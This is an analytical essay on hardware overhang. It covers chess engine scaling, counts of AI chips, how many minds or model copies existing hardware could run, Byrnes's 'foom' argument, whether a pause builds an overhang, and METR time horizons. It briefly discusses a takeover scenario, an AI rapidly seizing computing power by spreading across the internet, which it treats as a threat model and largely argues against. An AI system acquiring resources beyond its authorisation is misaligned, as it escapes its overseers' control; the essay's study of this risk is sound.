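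Garry Kasparov, the world champion, had a rating of about 2850 when IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips, beat him in 1997. Stockfish 8 reached 2850 with 68 million instructions a second, and a 486 desktop processor from 1994 could run 70 million. With Stockfish 8, an ordinary computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimated the overhang at slightly more than ten years at most, or two to three orders of magnitude of computing. Hardware that could run one player of a given strength with the old software could run 100 to 1,000 with the new.

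In July 2021, hippke made a second attempt in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He looked up how many positions Stockfish could examine per second on real old processors, instead of converting from a general measure of speed. This moved the date at which Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer to 1997, the year Deep Blue beat him. Programs of the time did not reach that level on home computers until about 2006, so the gap was still around ten years. A commenter noted that Stockfish 8 dated from 2016, so the comparison covered about two decades of software development.

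The official ratings contain no jump of that size. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) follows the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018 and finds no discontinuity of ten years or more. The largest was a four-year jump in 2008, when the association started using faster computers just as a strong new version of the program Rybka appeared. Hippke thought the jump was peculiar to this list, but AI Impacts cites earlier research in which two other lists also jumped at about that time without a change of hardware. Progress was otherwise very regular. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that computers were playing at some human level by 1957 and took until 2006 to pass the top human rating.

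A ten-year overhang is consistent with a smooth record because the record compares each year's best program with the previous year's, and programmers improved chess software in many small steps. Hippke paired old computers with much later software. If Stockfish 8 had appeared in 1997, home computers would have gained about nine years of progress at once, slightly below AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity. Nobody could have released it then, perhaps partly because the computers that could run it were too slow for developing it. Stockfish's developers test their changes by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on the machines of the 1990s.

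Christiano had asked hippke about the reverse experiment, running an old program on a new computer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke first tried Rebel 6, from a series that had been among the strongest in the world in the 1990s. It lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, so hippke could not calculate how much weaker it was. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to play equally well, while good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster over the same period. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing closed between 30% and 50% of the gap, depending on how hippke measured it, and better software accounted for the rest. These were games of 30 seconds or less, and longer ones might give a different split. But a 32-fold reduction in the computing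 needed, spread over ten numbered versions, is what one would expect if an overhang builds up gradually and programmers use it up at the same pace.

Chess is only one game, and progress in it is unusually easy to measure. Programmers had worked on it since the 1950s and could use ratings to check whether each change was an improvement. An ability without such a measure could develop less smoothly. The size of the overhang may also differ for other tasks. Hippke suspected that many tasks have a minimum hardware requirement that no software can avoid, and gave the example of driving a car with an Atari. Even in chess, better software saved less computing power on very slow machines.

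Leela Chess Zero, a program that relies on a neural network, performed worse on old hardware than Stockfish. On a 200 MHz Pentium it reached a rating of about 3000, and Stockfish 8 could reach the same rating with roughly half the computing power. Some old machines may be unable to run such a network at all. Hippke argued more generally that if AGI needs a particular kind of chip, or more memory than older machines have, most existing computers will be useless for it, and the overhang will be small until manufacturers have made enough of the right hardware.

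## The overhang question in AI's own record, 2023 to December 2026

Grace's 2016 estimate covered all the world's computers, most of which did other work. AI now runs mainly on specialised chips in large data centres, and manufacturers have since made these chips in very large numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates how many exist in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a 2022 chip from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips by comparing their peak 8-bit operations per second with the H100's, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many counts as 2.3 H100s.

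Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so only some 12 to 16 million were probably running. Epoch AI calculated that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. According to its October 2026 analysis, this growth slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year from 2024.

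Very little of this hardware existed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Epoch AI's figures for that year, which leave out some manufacturers and months, add up to fewer than 300,000 H100-equivalents. Companies bought most of the hardware later, to run and improve software that already worked, whereas in a hardware overhang the hardware exists before the software.

It came quickly because a different kind of reserve already existed. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026), Steve Newman points out that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to new designs. Vast amounts of digital text were available for training, and most office work was already done on computers, where AI could take it over. Newman calls this an overhang, but he means the capacity to make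 chips and use AI, not idle computers that could run it immediately.

### How many minds, and how many models

An H100 does about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, according to the essay *Slowdown After 2028*. The chips running at the end of 2025 therefore had a combined peak speed of:

- 12 million × 10^15 = 1.2×10^22 FLOPS
- 16 million × 10^15 = 1.6×10^22 FLOPS

AI Impacts' highest estimate of the combined computing power of all the world's computers in 2015 was 1.5×10^21 FLOPS. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.7×10^21 FLOPS.

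Dividing the new totals by the same brain estimates that Grace used gives an updated count of minds:

| Brain estimate | All computers, 2015 | AI chips, 2025, at 16 bits | AI chips, 2025, at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^13 FLOPS (lowest) | 7 to 50 million | 400 to 530 million | 0.8 to 1.1 billion |
| 10^18 FLOPS (median) | 200 to 1,500 | 12,000 to 16,000 | 24,000 to 32,000 |
| 10^25 FLOPS (highest) | less than one | less than one | less than one |

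The last column uses a rough rule from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that halving arithmetic precision doubles a chip's speed. Nobody knows what precision a mind would need, but that uncertainty changes the result by a factor of two, much less than the spread in the brain estimates. The chip speeds are peak figures, which real programs do not reach.

On the median estimate, the hardware could now match the staff of a large company rather than a large research department. The growth rate has changed more. At the 25% a year that Grace assumed, the number of minds would take about 21 years to rise a hundredfold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year, and at that rate the same rise would take about five years.

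The brain is also no longer the only system that researchers can base these estimates on. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text the newest Nvidia chips, about 40% of the total capacity, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that was then the most capable one available to download, by Epoch AI's index. The paper measured text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusted its estimates using 111 real test runs of a closely related model. In those runs, the chips reached about 65% of their peak computing speed and 30% of their peak memory speed.

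The answer depends on how much text the model has to read before it writes:

- 8,000 tokens of input: 20 billion tokens of output a second
- 25,000 tokens: 6 billion
- 128,000 tokens, as in long programming tasks: 500 million

The researchers assumed that each user wants at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing by 35 gives about 570 million, 170 million and 14 million simultaneous conversations.

These numbers strengthen AI Impacts' 2018 reply that a new AI system would replace many copies of a slightly worse one. Many AI chips, unlike ordinary office computers, already run language models, so a slightly better model would replace millions of copies of existing ones.

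### From plenty to shortage

By 2026, AI companies were complaining that they had too few chips. Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* reports that OpenAI closed its video generator Sora to free computing power for other work. Newman reports that AI providers, especially Anthropic, were tightening usage limits and the price of renting four-year-old H100s had begun to rise sharply after years of decline. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were still asking for more. In November 2026, Epoch AI wrote that leaders at most major AI companies had said publicly that they wanted more chips than they could get.

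The main cause of the shortage was AI agents, which can work for minutes or hours on a single request. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. It called these estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are. It also found that existing chips could still have produced all the tokens people were using if requests were short or medium-length. The shortage was therefore most likely in long tasks.

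A hardware overhang is possible even during a chip shortage, because owners can switch chips already in use to more valuable work. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent a whole data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. A company with better software can therefore get a great deal of hardware, but it has to outbid everyone else who wants it.

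Acquiring existing chips could also add only a limited amount of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers that add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% to 51% of the chips then running. OpenAI, the largest user, had 10% to 15%. If it had acquired every other AI chip in the world, its computing power would have grown by a factor of seven to ten. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power every year, so that gain equals 1.4 to 1.7 years of its usual growth. By contrast, the AI that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 gained several orders of magnitude by spreading across the internet.

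The room for such a gain is probably shrinking. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their computing power grows a third faster than the total. After five years they have about 80%, which leaves little for them to take over.

A developer could also switch its own chips from research to running copies of a finished model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025, so a complete switch would roughly double the number of copies, a much smaller increase than the "train versus test" argument of 2018 implied. One premise of that argument looks right, since most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. But the argument left out how much hardware companies would already be using to serve customers.

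### Byrnes's argument for a much larger jump

All these limits apply to software of roughly the current kind. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that the important advance will be a different kind of software. "Foom" is forum slang for an extremely fast rise in AI ability.

Byrnes expects AI that far surpasses people to come from software that learns more like the human brain, rather than from large language models. He cites the brain as evidence that such software is possible, since people learn to do science and run companies without reading trillions of words. He thinks the brain's method of learning is fairly simple. If so, the new software would need far less computing power than language models do. He also thinks it would take very little work, perhaps 30 person-years at most, to get from a version that seems unimpressive to one that outperforms people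 at almost everything. The huge stock of chips bought for language models would already be available to run it.

This is a hardware overhang by AI Impacts' definition. The chips running at the end of 2025 could have run 12 to 16 million copies of the new software if each copy needed one H100, but only about a thousandth as many if each needed as much compute as the median estimate for the brain. Byrnes's conclusion therefore depends on the new software needing little compute as well as being powerful.

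Someone who expects language models to keep improving can reply that they will reach that level first, or will do much of the research that leads to the new software. Either way, the new software would appear in a world where strong AI was already doing much of the work, so the change would be smaller. Byrnes does not believe that language models will get that far. The rapid progress described below is evidence against his view, but it is not conclusive, because an approach can improve quickly for years and still reach a limit.

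Christiano's expectation that somebody will build a slightly worse version first is harder to apply here. Byrnes can accept that worse versions will exist, but he thinks they would look poor next to the language models of the day, so few people would invest in them or notice how close they were to something much better. Readers had raised the same worry about recognising partial success in breakthroughs generally.

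A reader asked Byrnes whether today's chips would suit such different software, while allowing that a poor fit might not matter if the software was efficient enough. Byrnes answered that graphics chips would not be the best possible design but would probably work well enough after some further work on the software.

Chip development gives some support to both. AI chips specialise in doing huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and they gained part of their speed by cutting numerical precision from 32 bits to 8 or 4. By Epoch AI's rough rule, software that needed 32 bits would run at about a quarter of the 8-bit speed, which would reduce the number of copies without removing the overhang. Software whose steps had to run one after another would be a more serious problem, since it could leave most of a chip idle.

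Even a very large saving in computing power might not count as a discontinuity on AI Impacts' measure. Newman reports that the major American developers have been cutting the cost of a given level of AI ability about tenfold a year. Software that suddenly made the same ability a thousand times cheaper would be three years ahead of that trend. To be ten years ahead, the software would have to make that ability ten billion times cheaper.

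### Whether a pause would build up an overhang

The overhang idea also appears in arguments against pausing AI development. If governments stop developers from training larger models but chip factories keep working, the gap between the largest model anyone has trained and the largest anyone could train grows every year. When the pause ends, developers can close the gap quickly, and society gets several years of progress in a short time. Opponents of a pause conclude that steady progress would be safer.

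The growth of the largest training systems shows how big the gap could become. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the roughly 24,000 chips that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022 with a data centre in Abilene, Texas, planned to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. Raw speed would increase about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. If training had paused from 2022 to 2026 and the same chips had still arrived, the first training system after the pause could have been about 160 times as fast as the last one before it. After a six-month pause, it would have been only about 1.9 times as fast.

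AI Impacts' formula would give the four-year case a score of zero, as it does any catch-up that only restores the old trend. But the change could be abrupt for people living through it. They would have spent four years getting used to GPT-4-level AI, and any laws, safety tests and security measures based on experience would have been designed for that level.

The argument's weakest assumption is that the same chips would have been built even with a pause. Companies buy AI chips because they expect AI to make money. Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown that people wanted the product. If a pause had begun before that demand existed, much of the hardware would probably not have been built, so the 160-fold figure is a high estimate.

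A pause today would be different, because companies would still need chips to serve existing models. If governments restricted only the training of larger models, the growing use of agents could keep chip sales high, and developers could later use those chips for training. A pause that also limited chip production or data centre construction would leave a smaller overhang. If research on better algorithms continued during a pause, developers would have more efficient methods as well as more chips when it ended.

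Developers also might not be able to use all the spare hardware at once. They would have to connect enough chips to work on one model and find out whether their methods still worked at the larger scale. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take significantly longer to get from start to product, and that investors prefer to scale up in steps so they can judge the returns before spending more. Longer projects and stepwise investment would both spread the catch-up over more time.

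AI Impacts searched for historical examples of such a catch-up in 2023 and found no good one, so the argument has little historical support. But the wars and other events that caused the pauses it examined may also have interrupted the supply of whatever the technology needed. Few of those pauses are likely to have resembled a ban that left a fast-growing supply industry unaffected.

### Applying the measure to time horizons

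The best recent data for checking whether AI progress has jumped comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR measures models' time horizons, mostly on software tasks. A time horizon of one hour means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human an hour. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about one hour and had been doubling roughly every seven months. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

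Going from 1 hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings. AI Impacts' formula then gives:

- progress at the earlier pace: 4.75 × 7 months = 33 months
- time that passed: 20 months
- lead over the earlier trend: 13 months, or about one year

Several models shared this gain. Even if one model had made all of it in a day, the jump would have been 33 months of progress, far below the ten years that AI Impacts required for a moderate discontinuity. A sudden ten-year jump would need about 17 doublings, or a factor of about 140,000. Starting from 27 hours, it would produce a model that could do tasks that would take one person about 1,900 years of full-time work. METR could not test such a model in the usual way, because it could not time a person on tasks that long.

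This is an illustration, not an AI Impacts finding. METR based the 27-hour figure on a newer, harder set of tasks than it used in March 2025, so part of the difference between the two figures may come from the tasks.

The pace of progress did change sharply. METR's latest estimate is a doubling every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as before. In AI Impacts' historical trends, sharp changes of pace nearly always came with a jump equal to at least ten years of progress, but no such jump happened here. This is weak evidence against a general link between the two, because a ten-year jump is almost impossible in a trend this fast. At the new pace, it would take 33 doublings, or a factor of about ten billion. The reader who objected in 2020 to counting jumps in calendar years had this kind of trend in mind.
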